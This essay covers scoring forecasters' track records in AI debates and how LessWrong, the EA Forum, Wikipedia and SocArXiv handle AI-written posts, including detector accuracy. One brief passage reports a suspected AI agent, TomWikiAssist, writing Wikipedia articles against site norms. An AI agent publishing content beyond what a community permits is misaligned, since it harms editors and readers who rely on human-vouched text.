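The commonest way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If *p* is the stated probability of an event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the score over *N* questions is

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Suppose two commenters give the same answers to the same ten questions and get seven right, but one always claims to be 95% sure and the other 70%.

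| | Penalty for each right answer | Penalty for each wrong answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (95%) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| Calibrated (70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so the overconfident commenter did worse than someone who admitted to knowing nothing.

Ten questions are too few to rely on, however. If both commenters have a 70% chance of being right on each question, the overconfident one comes out ahead whenever they miss no more than one, which happens about 15% of the time. In general, if someone is right with probability *p* and overstates it by *d*, the calibrated commenter's expected lead is *d*² per question, while luck typically moves the lead on a single question by 2*d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Luck averages out as questions accumulate, and the expected lead reaches twice its standard error after

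*N* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

questions. That is 54 questions in this example, at which point the overconfident commenter would have only about a 2% chance of winning. If they had claimed 80% instead of 95%, it would take 336.

These figures also assume that the questions are independent. Ten forecasts about next year's benchmark results may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one would.

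Very few writers on AI have close to 54 scored forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Building this record took eight years of unusual diligence, and it still doesn't show how sure the authors were of each prediction.

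Scoring has a big advantage for dissenters because the majority doesn't vote on the result, whereas readers could lower a dissenter's karma within an hour of his posting a forecast. Suppose the forum gives an outsider's forecast a 20% chance and he gives it 90%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, he scores 0.01 and the forum 0.64 if it comes true. If it doesn't, he scores 0.81 and the forum 0.04.

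### Bets and stated confidence

Anyone can build a record by forecasting on Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities on public questions, or by answering yearly surveys. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one such survey. Someone who wants to test a confident commenter can offer them a bet.

Suppose the bluffer claims to be 95% sure, and a critic offers a bet in which the bluffer wins $10 if he is right and pays $90 if he is wrong. Someone who is right 95% of the time gains an average of $5 per bet, and someone who is right 70% of the time loses an average of $20. So if the bluffer refuses, readers have some reason to doubt his 95%. But he may refuse because he doesn't have $90 to spare, or because he suspects that the critic knows something he doesn't.

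A pessimist who bets on extinction can't collect after winning. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having Caplan pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

People easily read too much into one result. Christiano and Yudkowsky publicly disagreed about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with Christiano putting the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* lists the lost bet among Christiano's missteps but still ranks him somewhat ahead of Yudkowsky as a forecaster. If the two figures had been exactly 8% and 16%, a reader who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, which is a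 real but small update.

The easiest tool to use is the "epistemic status", a line at the head of a post in which the author says how sure they are and how much work they did. It helps readers when it is honest, but an author can bluff without penalty. Most such lines are also too vague to score, though there are exceptions. In a 2022 post about someone else's track record, one author warned that there was roughly a 50% chance he would eventually want to correct something in it, and he later published a list of things he would change.

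### LessWrong's annual review

Since 2019, LessWrong has also asked its users to review each year's posts after at least another year has passed. The delay gives them time to see whether an argument that seemed exciting at first has been useful to anyone. Users nominate posts, write reviews of them and then vote for or against them from a limited budget, with strong votes using up disproportionately more of it. The site published the results for 2023's posts in February 2025.

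It is hard to say how far this later judgement departs from first-week karma. The closest figure comes from the EA Forum's Decade Review, whose ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with total karma. Total karma includes votes from people who found a post years later, so the correlation with first-week karma may well be weaker. Reviewers on both sites can also see the old scores, and they are more likely to remember popular posts.

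The review is probably better at demoting overrated posts than at rescuing underrated ones, because somebody has to remember a post to nominate it. If the outsider's reanalysis sank to −5 in its first week, few people read it, so few could nominate it. Like karma, the vote measures what users valued, but users can also say in written reviews whether a post was right. One person looking back at a LessWrong post about old predictions thought its author had misread the current evidence in several places, but still valued the exercise.

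### Which of Yudkowsky's predictions count?

The best-known argument over a track record in this field began in June 2022, when Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently started saying in public that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and some newcomers to the community were frightened. Garfinkel responded by arguing that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

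Garfinkel gave six examples. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI beyond human level by around 2008 or 2010. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008, he expected a few programmers with a deep insight and little computing power to produce an AI that would rapidly improve itself. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite their large gaps, had relied on a mathematical argument about rational agents that later critics found weak, and had never publicly reckoned with this record.

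Garfinkel acknowledged that the examples were cherry-picked. He thought this was fair when writing about someone who was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. A reader of the version linked on LessWrong asked, "why not make them not-cherry-picked?" When Garfinkel later described how he wrote the post, he said he had read old papers and mailing lists, picked the examples that came to mind, and not wanted to spend the time on a full count.

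Without that count, the list can't show how reliable Yudkowsky is. Someone who got 90 of 100 bold predictions right would have enough misses to fill it, as would someone who got four of ten right. Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't given enough support for his main claim, and that he should either have defended it properly or presented the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

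Critics also disputed which examples belonged on the list. One compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that most teenagers don't found an organisation and spend years acting on their essay, and that the old prediction closely resembled the current one. Another commenter instead thought better of Yudkowsky for acting on what he believed.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, objected more fundamentally that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people without embarrassing misses have never made a big claim. He added that people who adjust their views towards those of people they respect will look better calibrated than people who state what their own reasoning implies. If everyone then defers to those who look better calibrated, they will be following people who are themselves deferring, and original thinkers will lose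 influence. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but preferred to correct for that and still take his general outlook seriously.

Rohin Shah of DeepMind answered that exact probabilities matter a great deal to people who must act now. Work to prevent extinction from a pandemic makes a difference in only one world in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in more than half of worlds if the figure is below 50%. A funder who defers to the wrong person could therefore misjudge the value of such work by a factor of thousands. Ngo replied that funders should divide their resources among several outlooks instead of adopting one person's numbers. Shah accepted that this would make the calculation less relevant, but still thought the size of each outlook's share mattered.

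By the end they agreed that nobody should choose whom to trust by literally calculating a Brier score. Shah wanted people to ask how reasonable someone's stated beliefs were, given what others thought at the time. He thought the results of someone's past advice would be a better guide, but they would be far harder to assess.

One way to avoid cherry-picking is to choose a document before looking for its mistakes. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM: Whose Predictions Were Better?* (2023) reviews about 700 pages of their debate and compares how surprised each man's readers would have been by the outcomes, wherever good evidence has since arrived. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, was a dead end, and that AI would come before computer copies of human brains. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge, that improvements would spread between projects, and that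 computing power would matter enormously. The author puts Hanson slightly ahead.

This is much fairer than a list of misses, but it leaves room for judgement. The author skimmed parts of the debate and had to turn long arguments into short predictions. Yudkowsky has since said that he argued for simple, general designs of the kind that led to GPT-3. The author searched the text for this and couldn't find it, although some of what Yudkowsky did say points that way. A later commenter distinguished forecasters from astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that people later read as correct predictions. The commenter suggested that a prediction may have been astrology if its date has passed and informed readers still can't agree whether it came true.

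### Checking the AI 2027 timeline model

Readers can sometimes check a forecast's reasoning before the outcome is known. In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within about three years. The group also published a model of when AI would become that capable. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), written in the author's spare time, criticized the model in detail. titotal is a pseudonymous computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, but the model was only about 300 lines of code, and finding faults in such models is part of a physicist's job.

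Much of the critique concerns a curve for the length of task that AI can complete. In one version of the curve, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes *T* months and each one after it takes 10% less, then infinitely many doublings fit into

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*T* months.

Such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, and the starting point hardly affects the forecast. If *T* is five months and the target is a task of 1,000 hours, an AI that can now handle one-hour tasks reaches it in about 32 months, and one that can handle only one-minute tasks takes just eight months longer. With ordinary doubling every five months, the weaker AI would be about 30 months behind. A forecast that barely depends on what AI can do today needs a very good argument for its curve, and titotal found the argument weak.

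Eli Lifland, one of the authors, checked the critique for errors before it was published, and titotal calls the group open and helpful. They had already released an updated model, which addressed some of the objections but not most. One of the authors said the model had received about 5% as much work as the story, and that none of its earlier reviewers had raised these problems. The authors had used the model largely to check views they had formed in other ways. Many readers hadn't realised this, so the code probably led them to trust the date more than they should have.

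Others defended parts of the work. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique but argues that imperfect models are still useful. Its author had already set the chance of the odd curve to about zero when experimenting with the code. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, was grateful for the substance but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data, and he disliked the word "bad" in the title. EA Forum users gave the critique 286 karma, so at least one careful outsider was well received there.

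A bad model can still produce a good forecast, so the outcome needs checking too. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. Even this grading took judgement. A study published after AI 2027 showed that its starting estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers was too high. One of the forecasters explained under the AI Futures Project's post that this item therefore arguably got a worse grade than the year's progress deserved. An independent site described in *AI 2027 Tracker* also grades AI 2027, and lists the evidence for and against each claim and what would change the verdict.

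All this was possible because the authors had published their code and made definite predictions, whereas most people with a date in mind have never shown how they got it.

### Near-term accuracy and long-term risk

If a forum did collect good records, readers would want to use them to decide whom to believe about extinction. That assumes that people who predict the next three years well can also predict the next eighty well. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested part of this assumption with a four-month tournament it ran in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) and 89 experts predicted both near-term events and catastrophes.

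By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero.

This doesn't prove that near-term skill is useless for long-term questions. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, which makes a correlation with skill hard to detect. Many of the questions also concerned rare events or things that change slowly, and individual forecasters couldn't beat a rule that predicted no change. More answers will be available in 2030. For now, there is little evidence that the best short-term forecasters' estimates of extinction risk are more accurate than other people's.

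The results on AI are a reason not to rely on general forecasting skill alone. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by the date it did so, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Assuming that little will change is a good habit on most questions, but it failed on AI, the subject that matters most to these forums.

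### When the best forecaster is a program

AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the contest, which is open to people and machines. A good score is therefore no longer evidence that the forecaster is a human expert.

Whether a forecast came from a person or an AI hardly matters to a reader who only wants a probability. If the events a program rates at 80% happen 80% of the time, its forecasts are as useful as a person's, and anyone can get them cheaply. The source matters more when readers treat a score as a credential and trust a good forecaster's account of an experiment they can't check. Someone could copy an AI's answers for a few months, build an excellent record, and then cite it to support hints about experience they don't have.

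Even in the 2022 tournament, someone who copied the crowd would have looked like an expert, because the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. A forum could deal with copying by scoring people on how much they improve on the AI and crowd forecasts available when they posted. But a real expert's lead over those forecasts may be small, and detecting a small lead can take hundreds of questions.

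Forecasts that follow from a person's own work are more promising. Suppose the specialist predicts that the next public version of the model will fail a particular test, and the AI forecasters, who haven't seen her logs, give this a 10% chance. If it fails, readers have a good reason to think she knows something, and she hasn't had to publish anything her employer forbids. One such success could be luck, but if the 10% figures were right, three independent successes would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The bluffer can't copy these forecasts from an AI that disagrees with them, but he can copy hers once she posts them, so the forum would need to record who posted first.

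## Labels, disclosure and detectors for AI-written posts

Many readers of an argument or an account of an experiment want to know whether a person vouches for it, while readers who only want a probability can take it from a program. Several sites tightened their rules on AI-written text in 2026, in quite different ways.

| Site | Rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | AI text must sit in marked blocks | A detector rejects posts with too much unmarked AI text |
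| EA Forum | Authors may use AI text | A detector labels posts by how much AI text they contain |
| English Wikipedia | AI may not write or rewrite articles | Editors compare the text with its sources and the site's policies |
| SocArXiv | Moderators turn away "slop" | Moderators use their own judgement |

### LessWrong's marked blocks

LessWrong's 2025 policy banned AI text from a newcomer's first contribution but let established users publish it after heavy editing. They had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, add significant value, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, vouch for the whole result, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Moderators can recognise that style but can't check how long an author spent. They say the style rule amounted to a ban in practice, and that they enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently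 on everyone else.

Under the policy LessWrong announced in 2026, established users may publish AI text if they put it in a block that names the model. The rule covers text that a model wrote and a person edited, or that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Authors don't have to mark light edits, computer code, or facts and arguments they found with a model's help and wrote up in their own words. One user worried that this made it risky to discuss a topic with a chatbot at all, since the chatbot might suggest the best available term. A moderator replied that the rule was about copying whole phrases.

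The software rejects a post if its unmarked text scores above a threshold on an AI-text detector, which estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. This rule used to apply only to new users but now covers established ones too, and the moderators said they would also make the threshold stricter. Putting AI text in marked blocks helps newcomers little, because moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly AI text.

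The 2025 rule on autonomous AI agents still applies. An agent may post only with a human who has an account, puts substantial thought into the text and vouches for it. The only exception is an agent that has little-known information and good reason to think publishing it would substantially improve humanity's future.

The blocks differ from ordinary text mainly in their font, and several readers didn't notice the one in the announcement. Habryka made them unobtrusive because he thought authors would avoid a conspicuous block. He said anyone curious could find out within five seconds whether a passage was in one. Another commenter, who dislikes AI-assisted writing, was happy with the subtle design because authors would use it and he would then know whom to ignore.

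### The testimony argument

The moderators' main reason for the blocks comes from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT. TsviBT argues that readers can't check most of what they read, including expert opinions and personal observations, so they have to treat a sentence as somebody's assertion. An author who asserts something stakes some reputation on it. Others can ask what a term means or which alternatives the author rejected, and can later remember whether the author was right.

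Readers also need to know where a claim started. If Bob and Carol both say Alice is dishonest, but each heard it from Eve, there is only one source. Similarly, two people who post a claim from the same chatbot may look like independent sources.

TsviBT considers three cases in which someone might post AI text. If the text contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, they don't know it well enough to publish it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If it contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it. The second claim seems the weakest, because someone can check a result thoroughly and still write slowly or badly, especially in a foreign language.

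The essay also claims that current models have no thoughts of the relevant kind behind their words. LessWrong's policy doesn't depend on this, since a model's beliefs wouldn't be the poster's beliefs even if it had some. The moderators imagine a reader asking why an author is so confident of a claim, and the author realising that they aren't confident of it, because a model wrote the sentence. This can happen even if the author wrote the first draft, since models often add or remove qualifications when they edit. Misstated confidence is a serious fault on forums where readers judge people partly by how confident they say they are.

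One critic answered that readers often care more about whether a text is true than about who produced it. If a model writes a mathematical proof that a computer can check, then explains it in ordinary language, readers don't need a person to vouch for it. The testimony argument therefore matters most where readers have to take someone's word, as they do with the specialist whose logs are secret. The outsider's readers can repeat his analysis because his data is public.

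A LessWrong moderator who wanted a stricter policy argued that someone who posts a text implicitly vouches that each statement is interesting and worth including in the conversation. An author who hasn't read the text closely can't honestly do that, even if every statement turns out to be true.

### Dictation, translation and writing aids

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He pointed out that the new rules seemed to require a block around several of his popular posts, and he expected readers to see the block as a reason to skip them. Habryka replied that he hadn't been thinking of transcription, and that lightly edited transcripts needed no block. Another moderator added that the detector wouldn't have flagged any of the four posts Nanda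 had listed.

Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. Habryka said this was roughly his own standard, but that people, including many with high karma, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Another user's experience supports him. The user had Claude clean up dictated drafts for two thirds of a long series and at first noticed no loss of quality. On rereading, the user found that the drafts skipped too much for other readers to follow, and replaced almost every sentence by hand.

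Authors who are unsure can ask the moderators for an exemption before publishing. This probably works better for Nanda, whose work the moderators know, than for a stranger whose text gets the same detector score.

Some people depend on a model to make themselves understood. One commenter under the 2025 policy said that Claude translated their unusual way of thinking into normal language. In one discussion, a comment they wrote with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, while one they wrote alone had 1. Two comments are weak evidence, but they show why such a person might feel that the rules put them at a disadvantage.

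LessWrong now advises people who aren't fluent in English to write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation with no rewriting. The moderators say the result usually reads well and doesn't trigger their detector. Both LessWrong and the EA Forum use Pangram, a commercial detector. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the program's intended scope. A writer who follows LessWrong's advice carefully could still get a high score.

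### Automatic labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum initially asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of their posts. Some people disclosed that they had used AI for feedback or research, which the rule didn't require. Others published low-effort AI posts under their own names and claimed to have edited them substantially. The disclosures were unreliable, and only the honest ones put readers off.

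On 3 July 2026 the EA Forum (2026) replaced disclosure with an automatic Pangram scan. A post now gets one of three labels ("Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written") or none. The moderators had already been using Pangram privately and thought it remarkably accurate. They chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see their label by saving a draft and can ask the moderators to change it.

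The moderators call this a "liberal" policy, between banning AI text and relying on karma alone. They rejected a ban because some writers find AI very helpful and some readers don't mind it. They didn't want to rely on karma alone because many AI posts look worth reading, and readers discover only afterwards that they contain one or two ideas and a lot of padding. The policy recommends using AI to correct grammar, comment on a draft or find statistics, provided the author checks the sources. Someone who fed popular posts into a model to generate thoughtful-looking replies and build a reputation would be banned for spam.

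### Wikipedia and SocArXiv

English Wikipedia's guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), only told editors not to use language models to create new articles from scratch. Editors extended it to rewriting on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors joined the discussion and that the proposal had overwhelming support. Earlier that month, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, noted that such an agent can work 24 hours a day and do much more damage than a human editor.

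The guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, lets editors accept a model's suggestions for their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content. Editors may also use a model to translate if they are fluent enough, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the German Wikipedia had adopted a similar ban in February, with almost two thirds of participants in favour.

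Wikipedia adopted the ban because AI text often breaks its content policies, for instance when a model changes a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it. An editor who suspects AI can check the sentence against the source without establishing who wrote it. The guideline says style alone doesn't justify sanctions, because some people write like language models. Checking sources is fairer than relying on a detector score, but it wouldn't work for a LessWrong post that reports original research.

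In November 2025, SocArXiv, an archive for social science papers, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators. Its director, Philip Cohen, then announced a policy that relies on human judgement rather than deferring to automated systems. He said the moderators would try to be fair but couldn't promise "an algorithmically pure policy".

People are mediocre at recognising AI text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at an American university to judge up to 100 essays each. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The researchers didn't know who had written the essays, so they had to treat a detector's labels as correct. SocArXiv's moderators may do better at their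 task, because they can reject a paper that lacks substance without deciding whether a model wrote it.

### How a detector works

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. A language model estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. If these probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, the text's perplexity is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Some detectors measure perplexity, which is lower when a language model gives the words in a text higher probabilities. The perplexity is 5 if the model gives every word a probability of 1/5, and 50 if it gives every word 1/50. Language models tend to choose likely words, so a low value suggests that AI wrote the text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) distinguishes these detectors from ones that compare the probabilities from different models, and from classifiers, which learn the difference between human and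 AI writing from examples.

Nakajima and Mizuno built classifiers, the same kind of tool as Pangram, for *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). They took 4,000 abstracts published years before ChatGPT, had 23 language models rewrite each one, and trained the classifiers on the originals and the rewrites. They set the threshold so that the classifiers would wrongly flag 1% of other human-written abstracts. When a classifier was tested on the same model it was trained to detect, it typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites.

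Forums often have to judge text from models released after their detector was built. In the study, classifiers trained only on a company's earlier models still caught at least 85% of the rewrites from most new ones. But they caught only 26.6% from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% from Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

When the researchers ran all 23 classifiers and flagged any abstract that at least one of them picked out, they caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. A single classifier trained on text from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human-written abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts.

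A plagiarism checker can show the passage an author copied, but an AI detector gives a score without comparable evidence. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) makes this comparison and warns against reading the score as a degree of certainty. An author who disputes a label therefore has no specific evidence to rebut, though saved drafts or a record of edits might persuade a moderator.

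### How accurate is Pangram?

Independent researchers have tested several versions of Pangram on texts that almost certainly predate AI writing. Nakajima and Mizuno tested it on scientific abstracts, and Isley and colleagues on admissions essays from before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested it on old web pages, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) on abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) on a mix of texts that included news articles and Reddit posts.

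| Test | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| Isley and colleagues | 0.0% to 0.1% | Not measured |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of non-English texts |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | 0% | 19.4% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0 of 200 | 0% |

These false-positive rates (the shares of human-written texts that Pangram marked as AI-written) are very low. A 2025 comparison by Jabarian and Imas also found that Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy, according to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026). Pangram's miss rates vary much more. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. It also missed over 96% of AI rewrites that had been further processed to seem human,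 according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. The absence of a label is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a post.

Detectors have more trouble with texts that mix human and AI writing. When Isley and colleagues also counted Pangram's "mixed" verdict, Pangram flagged 1.4% to 2.8% of the old essays. The EA Forum's "Partly AI-written" label may have a similar weakness, depending on where the moderators set its boundary. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts after light AI editing. LessWrong allows light AI editing, so an author could follow the policy and still get an automatic rejection. None of these tests used posts from LessWrong or the EA Forum, so the error rates there could differ.

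### Writers who aren't native speakers

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study of older detectors, described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven popular detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The foreign students used a narrower range of words, which lowered their essays' perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays.

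The effect doesn't appear in every language. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers. Newer English-language detectors may also be fairer. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. Their main detector was GPTZero, a competitor of Pangram, so the result is encouraging but doesn't settle whether detection is fair on the forums.

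Even accurate labels could affect foreigners more. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of the international applicants and 38.6% of the domestic ones. If the difference reflects actual AI use, a perfect detector would also flag a larger share of the international applicants. People who write in a second language often benefit more from a model's help, so they also lose more on a forum that discourages AI text.

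### How many accused posts are human?

A false-positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 1% of the accused posts are human. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts, of which 50 are AI-written, and its detector catches 80% of those. It flags 40 AI posts and about 10 of the 950 human ones, so about a fifth of the accused authors wrote their own posts. In general, if *s* is the share of AI posts, *c* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, then

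human share of accused posts = *f*(1 − *s*) / (*f*(1 − *s*) + *cs*).

The table uses *c* = 80% throughout.

| False-positive rate | 5% of posts are AI | 20% are AI | 50% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| 3% | 42% | 13% | 4% |
| 12% | 74% | 38% | 13% |

At the false-positive rates researchers measured for Pangram's plain "AI" verdict, nearly all accused posts really are AI-written. At a false-positive rate of 3%, close to the worst result when "AI" and "mixed" verdicts are counted together, the share of accusations that are correct depends heavily on who is posting. Such a detector might be acceptable for new accounts if half of their posts are AI-written. Among established authors who rarely use AI, it could make two false accusations for every three correct ones.

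New models make a detector's flags less reliable. If the detector catches only 20% of AI posts, as Pangram did with Muse-Glimmer, then in the example with 1,000 posts it correctly flags 10 posts and still wrongly flags about 10 written by humans. About half of the flags are wrong, although the false-positive rate hasn't changed.

Mistakes also add up for people who write a lot. If 1% of human-written posts are wrongly flagged, someone who publishes 50 has a 39% chance of at least one false accusation. At 0.1%, the chance is 5%. A wrongly flagged author on the EA Forum gets a label they can dispute, while an established user's post on LessWrong doesn't appear until a moderator corrects the mistake.

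The stakes are higher at conferences, where an honest researcher could lose a publication to a false positive. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one category of submissions with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 papers without review, 18.4% of those screened. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would account for no more than 10 of those rejections.

### Stigma, and proposals to judge only quality

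Some users think a forum should ignore who or what wrote a text. One LessWrong commenter compared the restrictions to xenophobia and proposed a separate section for AI-assisted writing, so that people who disliked it could avoid it. In the comments on *a letter to the editor*, one user thought LessWrong's moderators mostly cared about quality anyway, and another replied that the 2026 policy was about to end that.

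Evidence suggests that readers mark down text they suspect of being AI-written, whatever its quality. In the study by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers rated such essays lower even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, or 2.6 points compared with applicants whose essays were equally good. But the university had banned AI, so the officers may have been punishing applicants for breaking the rule. Readers of a forum that allows AI text might be more lenient.

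A LessWrong user applied this worry to research, arguing that someone might spend weeks guiding an AI agent through good alignment research, only for readers to group it with careless essays. The user expected such people to publish elsewhere. A moderator answered that researchers may use AI freely and only have to mark the text it writes, that current models can't do useful alignment research by themselves, and that the list of rejected posts shows what unmarked AI text would do to the site.

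One user proposed a credit for trustworthy AI use, available to people with at least 100 karma. Holders could publish AI-assisted work without the usual mark, but would lose the credit if they repeatedly posted rubbish. An author who said "I stand by this text" would then have something to lose if it was bad. Suppose a careless author saves three hours by not checking a draft, and readers catch one careless post in five. The credit deters the author only if it is worth more than 15 hours of their time. That could work for regular contributors, but people with new accounts have little to lose and would still need another rule. Moderators would also have to decide which posts were rubbish, which takes time when the texts are long and fluent.

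Other proposals would give moderators less work. Authors could mark the parts they wrote themselves, which one user thought would feel more like an opt-in than a punishment. Readers could filter for posts without AI text. The editor could record how long an author spent on a draft and how often they changed it, although a patient author could fake that record too. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the older proposal for LessWrong, would allow AI text if a person had improved it before posting, but nobody can see the improvement without the original. Another user wanted AI models to have their own accounts, so that they could gain or lose karma for what they wrote.

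### Labelled posts that still crowd out newcomers

In 2026 a daily reader of the EA Forum complained that its list of all posts had become exhausting. It showed 15 to 20 posts a day, many of them long, with vague titles and a single upvote, from people who had just joined. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but most such posts turned out to be entirely AI-written. Pangram had already flagged many of them, but people had to open a post to see the label. The reader asked the forum to delete these posts or at least show the label earlier.

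One user objected that the complaint didn't explain what was wrong with the posts, and summarised three that seemed to contain reasonable ideas. This user worked more than 60 hours a week and often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not publishing it. After about six years in the community, they felt increasingly alienated by the hostility to AI text. The original complainant answered that they wanted stricter rules because AI posts were drowning out newcomers.

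Another user thought the forum should leave such posts to karma, since posts that are hard to assess get few votes and soon become less visible. But some readers have to open them first, and unknown authors depend on those same readers. Suppose 16 new posts appear, 12 of them AI-written, and a reader has time to open four. Without labels, the reader would open one human-written post on average, whereas labels would let the reader find all four. Deleting the 12 AI-written posts would help just as much, but it would also remove any good ones.

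The head of CEA's online team replied that users would ideally know from the labels before they started reading, and didn't see how a rule could treat all AI writing as bad. The team's head gave an example of good use, a post on animal-welfare technology whose authors had dictated their detailed thoughts to a model, which turned them into an article. The team still decides case by case whether to move poor posts off the front page, which may be too slow for accounts that post automatically.

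LessWrong rejects AI-written posts before readers see them, and there are few figures on how many. In early 2026, one user searched the public list of rejected posts and counted about 12 that moderators had rejected by hand for AI writing in six months. Software had made the vast majority of such rejections. The site had published 507 posts in February alone, so moderators rarely rejected posts for AI writing by hand. But the count doesn't show how many of the automatic rejections were mistakes, and the moderators have since extended automatic rejection to established users.

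### Authorship and truth

At best, a label shows who wrote the words. Commenters on the EA Forum disagreed about how much that matters. One valued the forum as a place to encounter other people's minds and felt entitled to know when an AI had written the text. Another pointed out that an author who checked every claim but let a model write the sentences would get a label, while someone who repeated an AI's faulty research in their own words would not.

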